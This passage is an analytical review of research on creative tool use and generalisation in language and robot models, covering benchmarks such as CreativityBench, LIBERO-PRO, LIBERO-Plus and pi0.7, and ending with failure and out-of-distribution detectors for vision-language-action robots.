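Qian and colleagues tested ten models. A program checked each model's chosen object and part against the official answer. When both were right, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored the proposed use from 1 to 5.

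| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Correctness of the use, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 2.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.48 |
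| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.72 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 2.66 |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% | 3.03 |

On average, the models chose the right object 51.5% of the time, but they chose both the right object and the right part only 19.1% of the time. Once they had the right object, they chose the right part about 37% of the time, which is better than guessing, since an object in the knowledge base has about seven parts on average. Still, they often found a plausible object without identifying what made it useful. Even when they chose the right part, the average score for correctness was only 3.03, mostly because they neglected conditions such as what the tool would act on.

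Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off. In the Qwen family, the score for object and part rose from 18.8% at 4 billion parameters to 24.8% at 14 billion, then only to 25.9% at 32 billion. The gain from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2 was also small.

Strong general reasoning did not guarantee success either. GPT-5.2 found the right part less often than Qwen3-32B but explained its correct choices much better. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a gap between discovering affordances and reasoning about them. The evidence for this gap is weaker than it appears, because the judge scored each model's explanations only on tasks where that model had chosen correctly. The two models may have succeeded on different tasks, some of which were easier to explain.

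Prompting made little difference. In a preliminary test on 100 MacGyver problems, Qian and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to list the tools, divide them into parts, work out their properties and check each step of its solution. On a five-point scale, its average score rose from 3.44 to 3.52 for feasibility and from 3.44 to 3.54 for physical accuracy, but the judge rated its solutions as less creative. When the researchers tried similar instructions on a tenth of the CreativityBench tasks, GPT-5.2's score went from 14.2% to 14.0%. Llama 3 70B and Ministral 3 14B each gained nearly four percentage points, a meaningful improvement from a base of under 20%.

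Scores fell sharply when the models had to request each object's description separately. Qwen3-32B dropped from 24.9% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2 from 14.2% to 8.3%. GPT-5.2 answered after an average of 2.6 turns, and in most of its failures it had never looked at the right object. This result is more worrying than the low scores with complete descriptions, because a robot also has to decide what to look at.

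### Pictures and training

A second study, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models do better when they can see the objects. Its benchmark, MM-CreativityBench, has 333 test tasks from the same knowledge base. An image generator produced a picture of each scene, object and part. The model sees the scene first and can then request a closer view of an object or part before it answers.

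The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, named the right object and part in 24.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 19.2%. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects on average. Qwen3-VL-32B inspected nearly five, but in three quarters of the cases where it chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one.

The pictures also changed which tasks were difficult. Rare uses were harder than common ones in the text benchmark, but not in the picture benchmark. Distractors with affordances similar to the right answer made the text task easier, perhaps because they hinted at what to look for, but often made the picture task harder. Adding pictures to 100 MacGyver problems also reversed the effect of detailed instructions on creativity. These conflicting results make it risky to draw general conclusions about what makes creative tool use difficult.

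The researchers then trained two smaller models on 868 other tasks, with different scenes and objects. The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate complete investigations, which the researchers had generated with the help of the knowledge base. In direct preference optimisation, they received pairs of responses to the same situation and learned to make the better one more likely. The worse response was a "hard negative", a fluent answer that, for example, claimed a property the picture did not show.

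The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.6% to 20.4% with fine-tuning alone, 24.0% with preference training alone and 41.7% with both. It also needed 6.2 turns per task, down from 18.9. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 19.2% to 39.3%. Training can therefore reduce the weakness in models this small. However, the training and test tasks were built from the same knowledge base by the same method, so part of the gain may reflect this benchmark's criteria for a good answer.

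### Do low scores mean that models cannot improvise?

One of the picture tasks shows why creative answers are hard to mark. A metal towel hook is pressing into a painted bathroom wall, and the user needs something to prevent dents. The official answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower curtain rod. An untrained model chose a microfibre towel, which was marked wrong. The pad would probably stay in place better, but many people would be happy with a folded towel.

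Qian and colleagues acknowledge that other solutions may exist and defend the single answer as a way to compare models consistently. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. In the text benchmark, the judge gave GPT-5.2's proposed actions an average of 4.30 out of 5 for feasibility when the model named the wrong object and part, and 4.39 when it named both correctly. The judge overwhelmingly preferred the official answers in direct comparisons, but it had been shown the written justification for them. Many of the GPT-5.2 answers marked wrong could be workable alternatives. This explanation fits Qwen3-32B less well, since its feasibility score fell from 3.23 to 2.69 when it named the wrong object.

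GPT-5.2 also wrote the tasks and most of the material behind them, yet it gave the intended answer less than a fifth of the time. Inventing a story around a known use may be much easier than finding the use from the story. The intended answers may also be less distinctive than the researchers hoped.

The results for people are the best reason to interpret the scores cautiously. Qian and colleagues gave 100 of the text tasks to ten people with a background in science or engineering. The participants found the right object in 45.0% of cases and the right object and part in 14.6%, which is below the average model's score on the full set. The researchers attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. That explanation is plausible, and it means that a low score can have causes other than an inability to improvise. Afterwards, the participants rated the official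 solutions 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, which suggests that the answers were mostly sensible but not always clearly the best.

The most recent models in the two studies were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and developers have released stronger ones since. The small benefit of using a larger model within the tested families does not show how a model with different training would perform.

These objections don't explain away all the evidence of weakness. When another language model sorted a sample of the failures in the text benchmark, the most common cause was physical, such as relying on a part with the wrong shape or a property the object did not have. GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake with its chopsticks. Such mistakes can go unnoticed in a written answer because no one tries it with real objects.

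### Substitute tools on real robots

Researchers have begun to test this with physical robots. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) start with a robot arm that has learned to pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. They then take the stick away and offer other objects, such as a selfie stick, a walking cane, a curtain hanger and two crowbars. A substitute must be long enough, light enough for the arm and angled at one end.

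Their system, ToolAnalogy, discovers these requirements by experimenting in simulation. GPT-5.2 first suggests features of the hockey stick that might matter. Software then makes altered versions of the stick, such as ones with a shorter shaft, a different blade angle or more mass, and a simulated robot tries to pull the puck with each one. If changing a feature affects success, the system treats that feature as causal and records the range of values that work. The system then scans a real object with a depth camera and stretches its model of the hockey stick to match the object's shape. If the stretched model's values lie within the working ranges, the system works out where to grip the object and the real robot tries it.

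The researchers also tested the arm on scooping sweets from a bowl and a four-legged Spot robot on reaching a high shelf by stepping onto a crate or stool. They used trials on the real robots to determine which tools were suitable, and measured how many of these each method ranked at the top of its list.

| Task | ToolAnalogy | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a puck | 90% | 20% |
| Scooping sweets | 40% | 0% |
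| Reaching a shelf | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 received a picture of the objects and had to choose one for the task. Giving it the objects' three-dimensional shapes did not help. Its poor results support the finding that models struggle with physical detail, and here the right answer depended on what a robot could do rather than on a machine-made label. The successful system also relied on GPT-5.2 for its initial ideas, so a model that is bad at choosing tools can evidently still make useful suggestions if something else tests them.

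The advantage over other methods varied. An older vision model that predicts affordances also scored 66.7% on the reaching task, where the objects' familiar uses were a good guide. Each task had only a few suitable tools, so a single choice could change a score considerably.

ToolAnalogy covers a narrow part of improvisation, because the robot already knows the goal and the movement and only has to find a new object. It also learns the working ranges in advance, after which it takes about 12 seconds to assess each candidate object for pulling or scooping and about two minutes for reaching. *VLMgineer* (2025) gives the robot more freedom by having a vision-language model design a new tool and the movements for using it, which a search in simulation then refines. But someone has to make the tool before the robot can use it, so this is closer to engineering than to using objects already at hand.

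Simulation also misses properties that a picture does not show. Akbulut and colleagues report two wrong predictions in 24 cases, one because a toy shoe bent and the other because the simulator had distributed a metal spoon's weight incorrectly. The robot cannot correct its model of the shoe while holding it, so it moves on to the next object on its list. The system also ignores friction, because a robot has to handle an object to find out how slippery it is.

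## Generalising to unseen objects, places and tasks

The robot arm that pulled a puck with a substitute tool had already learned the movement, but a delivery robot that moves to another hospital may have to handle new objects, rooms and jobs, often all at once. Developers use "generalisation" to mean success with any of these, so two robots that both "generalise" may have few abilities in common. One might cope with any lighting, for example, but fail when a nurse rephrases a request.

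### Seven ways to change a task

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes by what they do to a policy's inputs, which are camera images and an instruction, and to the movements it produces. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, starts from a base task τ, which consists of a range of starting states, an instruction l and a rule for judging success. A tester then changes one thing to produce a new task τ′. The change is:

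- *visual* if the first camera images o₀ come from a different distribution, p_τ(o₀) ≠ p_τ′(o₀)
- *semantic* if the instruction differs, l_τ ≠ l_τ′
- *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently to succeed

One change can be of several kinds at once, which gives seven combinations. The base task here is "put carrot on plate".

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual | The light is dimmer |
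| Semantic | The instruction becomes "put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | The carrot looks the same but weighs more |
| Visual and behavioural | The carrot lies somewhere else on the table |
| Semantic and behavioural | The instruction becomes "put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | The instruction mentions the carrot's colour, and the colour changes in both the scene and the wording |
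| All three | A courgette replaces the carrot in both the scene and the instruction |

Moving the camera is a purely visual change, however different the picture looks, because the arm should still make the same movement. A purely behavioural change is a concept shift, such as the carrot's extra weight, which the robot can discover only by lifting it. The nurse's expectation that a machine will stop against the wall is another such case, although ★-Gen's examples of hidden changes are physical, such as friction and temperature.

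To test whether a robot follows instructions, a tester has to change the instruction and the required movement together, for example by leaving the scene as it was and asking for the carrot in the sink instead. If the tester only rewords the request and the right movement stays the same, a robot that ignores words altogether will pass.

Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy in more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering 14 of its 22 finer divisions. Open-source VLAs often had trouble with semantic changes, even though they build on models trained on internet-scale text. ★-Gen covers single changes to short tasks, but not longer tasks in which a robot must put familiar steps in a new order. Developers of robot models have recently begun to claim that their models show *compositional generalisation*, which means succeeding at a new task by combining skills learned separately.

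### How a high score can hide memorisation

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects, and most developers of VLAs report scores on it. By 2025, many models succeeded in over 90% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the benchmark tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a viewer to notice. A model could therefore score highly by recognising the scene and replaying the matching movement, much like the controller built from an enormous table.

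Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of such replay. They told a model to put the salad dressing in the basket but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm grasped at the empty space where the bottle usually stood. They also replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, and the arm still reached for the dressing with almost the same movement as before.

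LIBERO-PRO then introduces a benchmark of the same name that varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal and the surroundings. It tests the open-source model OpenVLA and two earlier models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than about 0.2 units of simulated distance from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped succeeding beyond about 0.4 units.

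The paper's headline result, a fall from over 90% to 0%, comes from the worst cases, which involved moved objects and changed goals. New colours, paraphrased instructions and different backgrounds often did less damage. Zhou and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the models understand much, and they are probably right, because a paraphrase has little effect on a policy that hardly uses the instruction.

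In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO's object-handling tasks and fell sharply only on the long tasks. They also changed the goal within a familiar scene, asking for the tomato sauce where the training recordings had asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. A robot that ignored words would fail only the second test, because the blank instruction did not change the movement it had to make.

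The models did use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every image, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. The models had learned something closer to a link between a scene and a movement than to a fixed movement that they would make without any visual input.

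### New camera angles and starting poses

Fei and colleagues also tested ten models on seven other kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Changing the camera position or the starting pose reduced performance the most. π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time on the original tasks, 15.8% with a different camera position and 6.6% with a different starting pose.

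The researchers call such changes modest, which is debatable for the camera. It was up to twice as far away in some tests and well round to the side in others. With a second camera on the wrist, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time after the outside camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version with only the outside camera. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of the object stays much the same.

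A robot in a new hospital would meet several of these changes together. To measure how they interact, Fei and colleagues compared success rates with neither change (s₀₀), one change (s₁₀ or s₀₁) and both (s₁₁). Their measure is a covariance, and with a little algebra one can show that it is negative exactly when

s₁₁ × s₀₀ < s₁₀ × s₀₁

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in familiar conditions, 60% with a moved camera and 60% with image noise. Each change preserves two thirds of the successes, so if the changes acted independently, the robot would succeed 40% of the time with both (90% × 2/3 × 2/3). In 2,000 trials per condition with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently reduced success more than this calculation predicts. Fei and colleagues call this a gap in compositional generalisation, though here the term refers to simultaneous disturbances rather than combined skills. A company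 that tests one change at a time will therefore overestimate how well its robot performs in new places where several conditions differ at once.

Training on varied data helped with some of these weaknesses. The researchers generated more than 20,000 successful recordings with the same kinds of change and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Developers have since tried other methods. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) published results for their own model, also called APT, alongside those for X-VLA, from late 2025. The table gives success rates on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in per cent. The OpenVLA-OFT figures are for a version trained on all of LIBERO's task groups together, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

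| What changed | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on varied data | X-VLA | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 89.7 | 63.1 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 61.0 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| Light | 85.0 | 73.2 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 88.2 | 93.6 |
| Background | 81.4 | 73.2 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
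| Noise | 79.0 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Total | 53.6 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

The two newer models, X-VLA and APT, handle new starting poses much better than the older ones. X-VLA scores 89.7% and APT 63.1%, compared with about 22% for the best of the three older models in the table. Both still struggle badly with camera changes, where they do worse than π0-FAST and the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. Training on varied data solved most of the camera problem but hardly helped with starting poses. No model in the table is good at everything, and models with similar totals of around 71% have opposite strengths.

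The version with the highest total score had also been trained on the kinds of change in the test, so its camera score is weak evidence of how it would handle a disturbance that nobody had thought to include. Xu and colleagues note that all seven changes leave the goal unchanged. LIBERO-Plus therefore measures how well a robot does a known task in altered conditions, and a model can score well on changes in wording by ignoring the instructions.

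### Why training can make instructions redundant

A recording of a robot at work contains hundreds of camera frames but usually only one instruction. In many datasets, the scene also makes the instruction easy to guess. If the images show a drawer, the instruction was probably to open or close it. Xu and colleagues use information theory to explain the consequences.

Let a be the action, v the images and ℓ the instruction, and let H stand for entropy, which measures remaining uncertainty. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the images are known, is

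I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

Entropy cannot be negative here, so this quantity is at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen the images. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, that uncertainty is no more than some small number ε, and therefore

H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε

The two entropies are the lowest training errors a policy can reach without the instruction and with it. So a policy that uses only the images can match the training data almost as well as one that also uses the instruction. Training does little to favour the more complicated policy, and the difference becomes obvious only when someone gives an unexpected instruction.

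APT's training separates the two sources of information. Like many VLAs, it has a large vision-language model and a smaller network, the *action expert*, which produces the movements. In the first stage, the action expert learns to predict movements from images alone. In the second, the researchers add the instruction and train the whole system together. They express this as

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

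where πᵖ gives the probability of an action for someone who sees the scene but has heard no request, and L measures how well the request fits that action. By the second stage, the images have little left to teach the action expert, so further improvement has to come mainly from the words. The entropy argument cannot prove that this works, because the possible improvement is still no larger than ε. The case for the method rests on experiments.

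Results on LIBERO-PRO have improved but are still poor. Xu and colleagues tested models on two of its hardest changes. In one, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same, and in the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. Replaying a training movement fails in both. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% throughout, π0.5 averaged 11% and the best version of APT averaged 27%. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in any task group. APT reached 62% in the group that tests spatial relations but only 12% on long tasks.

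The researchers also compared APT with π0.5 on a real robot, after training both on 30 demonstrations for each task. With familiar objects, the two performed about equally, with APT succeeding in 29 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 27. With new objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16. The researchers were testing their own method, which is a reason for some caution about the size of its advantage.

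Another of their tests combined two tasks that both models could do, storing items in a box and placing an object on a plate. Both models did well when a person gave one instruction at a time. When a single request covered both tasks, APT still did well, but π0.5 nearly always failed, typically by trying to put everything into the box. Zhou and colleagues had observed a similar failure in simulation, where a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when the instruction asked for one and then the other. In both cases the robot had the necessary skills but could not divide the request into steps and move from one to the next.

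All these models were trained on small, uniform sets of recordings before the tests, so they could easily have memorised them. Their failures are good evidence of what narrow training produces, but weaker evidence of what a VLA could learn from broader data.

### How π0.7 works

Physical Intelligence took a broader approach with π0.7, which it presented in April 2026. Ai and colleagues trained the model on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people doing chores, web material and attempts by the company's earlier models, including failed ones. They wanted to avoid training a separate version for each task, which developers commonly do to get good performance.

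π0.7 has about five billion parameters. Four billion belong to a vision-language model and 860 million to an action expert. It receives the current camera images, up to six frames of recent history from each camera, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt. From these it predicts an *action chunk*, a sequence of 50 motor commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands and then replaces the rest with a new prediction. It keeps moving while the model computes.

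The action expert begins each chunk with random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps, using a method called flow matching. This method can handle cases where several movements would be right. For example, a robot could reach round a jar on the left or on the right, but the average of the two movements would knock the jar over.

Training makes the recorded movements more likely, given the recent observations o and the prompt C. The quantity to maximise is the average of

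log π(a_t, …, a_t+H | o_t−T, …, o_t, C_t)

Earlier versions received only a short description of the task as C. The prompt for π0.7 can contain much more:

- the overall task, such as "peel vegetables"
- the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler"
- *episode metadata*, which give the length of the recording, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake
- the type of motor command
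- *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look shortly

The subgoal images supply details that words leave out. For example, "open the fridge door" does not specify where the gripper should hold the handle, but an image of the gripper on the handle does. While the robot works, a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces these images from the current camera views and the subtask. It makes new ones when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Because the generator was also trained on web images and videos, it can add knowledge of things the robots have rarely or never handled.

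During training, the researchers randomly leave out parts of the prompt so that the robot can later work without them. Only a quarter of the examples include subgoal images, which show the near future. These images make predicting the movement easier because the model only has to find the action that leads from the current image to the subgoal.

### Why it helps to label poor recordings

Robot developers often discard clumsy recordings because a policy that imitates everything will imitate the clumsiness too. Let q be the quality of an episode. Without labels, the policy learns the mixture

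P(a | o) = Σ_q P(q | o) P(a | o, q)

Suppose 60% of the recordings of a given situation show a shirt folded neatly and 40% show it crumpled. A policy that has learned this mixture perfectly will crumple the shirt 40% of the time. With labels such as quality, the policy learns a separate distribution of actions for each label, P(a | o, q), and the user can ask for the best. Physical Intelligence always prompts its robots with "quality 5", "mistake: false" and a speed faster than most of the recordings.

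The poor recordings are useful because they show more situations, including those a robot gets into after a mistake. The model also learns from them what a mistake looks like, and the label then steers it away from mistakes. The method can strengthen this effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without the metadata and exaggerating the difference.

Ai and colleagues tested the idea on folding T-shirts and shorts. They divided their recordings by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, each time with and without metadata. As the researchers added worse recordings, models with metadata kept improving, while models without it could get worse. In a separate comparison on laundry, espresso making and box building, leaving out either the metadata or the recordings of earlier models at work reduced performance, especially speed. Some of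 those recordings came from specialist models that had improved through trial and reward, so π0.7 could learn their skills by imitation.

The variety of the training data also mattered. The researchers trained one model without the most diverse fifth of their data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short tasks that neither had been trained on, although both had learned from the same amount of data.

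### Shirts on an unfamiliar robot and tasks in reverse

Most of the company's folding recordings came from a light two-armed robot. The researchers tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to steer precisely. The model had learned from recordings of UR5e arms doing other tasks, but never folding. With subgoal images, it folded the shirt in 80% of attempts and scored 85.6% on "task progress", which gives partial credit.

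For comparison, ten expert teleoperators, who control robots remotely, tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of experience, but none had folded shirts with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. Their success rate was 80.6% and their task progress 90.9%. The sample is small, and 80.6% does not match any whole number of successes in 30 attempts, so the result is best read as rough parity with people on their first few tries, who would presumably improve with practice.

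π0.7 folded with different movements from those in the folding recordings. Operators of the lighter robot often approach the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 used a vertical grasp on the UR5e, which suits its arms better. In another test, which involved putting shirts into a bag, the smaller robot needed one arm to hold the bag open, while a single UR5e arm could reach in from above and place the shirt. π0.7 switched to the single-arm method even though it had no recording of that method for this task. It may have drawn on other UR5e recordings for these movements, which would be a good example of recombination.

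The researchers also tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the recordings they had collected for that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. On the food task, it depended heavily on the subgoal images.

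In ★-Gen's terms, these requests changed the instruction and the required behaviour together, so a robot could not pass by ignoring the instruction, which is the fault the LIBERO studies exposed. But reversing two familiar tasks is a narrow test, and Physical Intelligence has not reported how π0.7 performs on LIBERO-PRO.

The developer ran all of these tests itself and chose the tasks, scoring rules and rival models. It sensibly excluded recordings of its models' attempts at the generalisation tests from the training data. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data but range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The comparison on real robots by Xu and colleagues comes from outside the company but covers the older π0.5.

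### Coaching a robot through the air fryer

π0.7 could do some short new tasks from a plain request, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, spinning a desk fan or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer tasks were different. When the researchers simply asked for a sweet potato to be cooked in an air fryer, the robot could not do it.

π0.7 succeeded when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The earlier models did very badly even with coaching, because they did not follow the individual instructions reliably. Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a second, high-level policy, so nobody had to steer the arms to collect new movements. This policy uses the scene, the overall task and the previous steps to generate the next instruction for π0.7. The robot could then load the air fryer without a person, and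 across five tasks it did roughly as well alone as with a coach.

The coach supplied the plan, and the high-level policy later learned it. The porter who talked the delivery robot past the folding screen supplied a plan in much the same way. Coaching is still a practical advance, because a hospital porter can give spoken instructions more easily than steer a pair of mechanical arms. But a robot that succeeds alone after coaching may still have been unable to work out the task without it.

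### From "not in the data" to "the model generalised"

The air fryer became the best-known example of π0.7's abilities, and of the dispute over them. The argument that the model generalised by combining separate skills needs four premises:

1. The training data did not contain the task.
2. The robot succeeded at it.
3. No training episode was so similar that the robot could have succeeded by repeating it with small adjustments.
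4. The decisive knowledge did not come from somewhere else during the test.

Physical Intelligence can support only a weak form of the claim about the data, which is that its own robot recordings contained no episodes labelled as loading an air fryer. The evidence that the robot succeeded is clearer, although partial credit can overstate its success. A robot gets one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so it can score 75% even if it leaves the fryer open.

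The claim about similar episodes is the hardest to defend. The Decoder reports that the company found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and material in DROID, a public collection of recordings from a different robot arm. The outlet looked at a DROID video in which that arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This is nearly the sweet potato task, apart from the object and the robot. The company calls those episodes "quite different" from what its mobile robot did.

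The robot also had help during the test. The person's instructions gave it the order of the steps, and in some runs the image generator gave it pictures of the intended result. One can reasonably count the generator as part of the robot, but not the person, so the argument supports at most a claim about how π0.7 carries out individual steps.

Ai and colleagues reply that a model may indeed succeed by "remixing" what it has learned, and that this is the essence of compositional generalisation. They add that the practical result is similar whether a behaviour is wholly new or recombines old parts, because either way the user can ask for a task without collecting data for it.

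The first part of the reply is right. A robot should not have to invent every movement from scratch, and people load unfamiliar appliances by drawing on familiar ones. π0.7 also cannot have replayed the DROID episode the way the LIBERO models replayed theirs, because the same motor commands would not work on a robot with different arms. It must have generalised, at least from one robot to another and from a bottle to a potato.

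But the reply does not answer The Decoder's objection. If one episode already contains the opening and the inserting in the right order, the robot has few separate parts to combine. Transferring a nearly complete example differs from assembling a task out of episodes with drawers, ovens and vegetables. The difference would matter to a hospital that wants a robot to load a steriliser that appears in no public dataset. The hospital has reason to expect success if π0.7 can assemble the task from its parts, but the air fryer result is little evidence that the robot will succeed if the model needs a close example.

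The shirt-folding result is better evidence because the company could check that none of its recordings showed a UR5e folding shirts, although the data included both folding and operating a UR5e. It only had to look at which robot made each recording. Searching a vast collection of household videos for everything that resembles an air fryer is much harder.

### A test that could settle the question

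Physical Intelligence could train three versions of π0.7. The first would learn from all the data. For the second, the company would remove every air fryer episode, including those in DROID, the videos of people, and the image generator's robot and video data. For the third, it would remove the same number of randomly chosen episodes with other kitchen appliances, to show how much losing data matters by itself. All three would then try to load the same air fryer in the same kitchens, with the same instructions at the same points, and the scorers would not know which version they were watching.

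If the version without air fryers did about as well as the version with random gaps, that would show π0.7 can assemble the task from more distant experience. If it failed while the other succeeded, that would show success depended mostly on the close examples. An intermediate result would also be informative, especially if the company removed the most similar episodes first and measured how quickly the success rate fell. The company trained eight versions from scratch for its laundry comparison, so cost should not rule out this experiment.

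The original vision-language model and image generator would still have learned about air fryers from the web. That knowledge might help a robot recognise the drawer or picture it open, but it does not include motor commands. The experiment would therefore test whether the robot can combine movements, not whether the appliance is entirely new to it.

People outside the company cannot retrain the model, but they could build appliances that did not exist when the company collected its data. Each would require familiar movements in an unfamiliar order, such as sliding a catch, lifting a lid and then pulling out a tray. The testers would first check that the robot can perform each movement separately, as Zhou and colleagues did with the bowl and the stove. They would then run the whole task twice, once with a coach and once from a single request, to separate the ability to carry out new combinations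 from the ability to plan them. They should choose the appliances before any trials and report every result, because a few successes out of many attempts would be weak evidence that the robot can handle the next hospital's equipment.

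## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and responding safely

Engineers cannot test a robot on everything it will meet in a new hospital, so they add monitors that raise an alarm while it works. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether the input is unusual. An uncertainty estimate measures how far the model is from favouring a single answer. A failure detector predicts whether the current action will go wrong. Unusual input, uncertainty and failure can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

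Suppose a ward hangs paper lanterns along its corridor for a festival. A delivery robot's camera images now look like nothing in its training data, but it only has to drive through as usual. In a corridor without lanterns, a nurse says "take this to the ward" to a robot that serves two wards. Nothing is unusual, but the robot has no good reason to prefer either ward. Later, with a familiar tray and a clear request, the gripper closes just short of the handle and the arm carries on as if it held the tray. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, shows similar failures in simulation, where robots missed an object and still went on to the placing movement.

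A general-purpose robot that raised an alarm and stopped at every unfamiliar task would be much less useful, because it would give up on many tasks it could have finished. *SAFE* reports that vision-language-action models (VLAs) typically complete 30% to 60% of attempts at unseen tasks.

### Distance in feature space

A neural network converts an image into successive lists of numbers, and the list just before the output contains its last-layer features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use these features to measure how unusual a situation is. After training a VLA, they run the training recordings through it once more and collect the features f. They then calculate the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. During use, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

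d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measure compares each difference with the feature's normal variation. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. A difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance, d², in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. Unlike plain geometric distance, the measure therefore does not depend on the units used for each feature.

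Many VLAs start each movement from random numbers, so their features can change even when the scene does not. Seligmann and colleagues use the same random numbers for every measurement to remove this variation. They also calculate a separate distance for each position in the planned sequence of movements and use the largest. The method needs the training data but no examples of failure. A hospital that buys a finished robot may not have that training data.

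Distance is often a poor sign of failure on new tasks. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detector based on Mahalanobis distance for OpenVLA had a balanced accuracy of 67.0% on familiar tasks and 51.3% on unseen ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored this low on unseen tasks even though this version could compare the features with those of earlier failed runs.

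### Disagreement between models or planned actions

To estimate uncertainty, engineers can train several copies of a policy and compare their outputs, which are usually similar where training data were plentiful but can differ elsewhere. Drawing several actions from one policy and measuring their spread takes less computation. On one graphics card, drawing ten actions instead of one still made two vision-language-action models about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, according to *SAFE*.

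Both methods can raise false alarms when a task has several good solutions. A robot that can grasp a cup by the handle or the rim may produce widely different plans that would all succeed. A real problem can also go undetected, because copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Park and colleagues found that detectors based on repeated sampling generally did worse than detectors trained on examples of failure.

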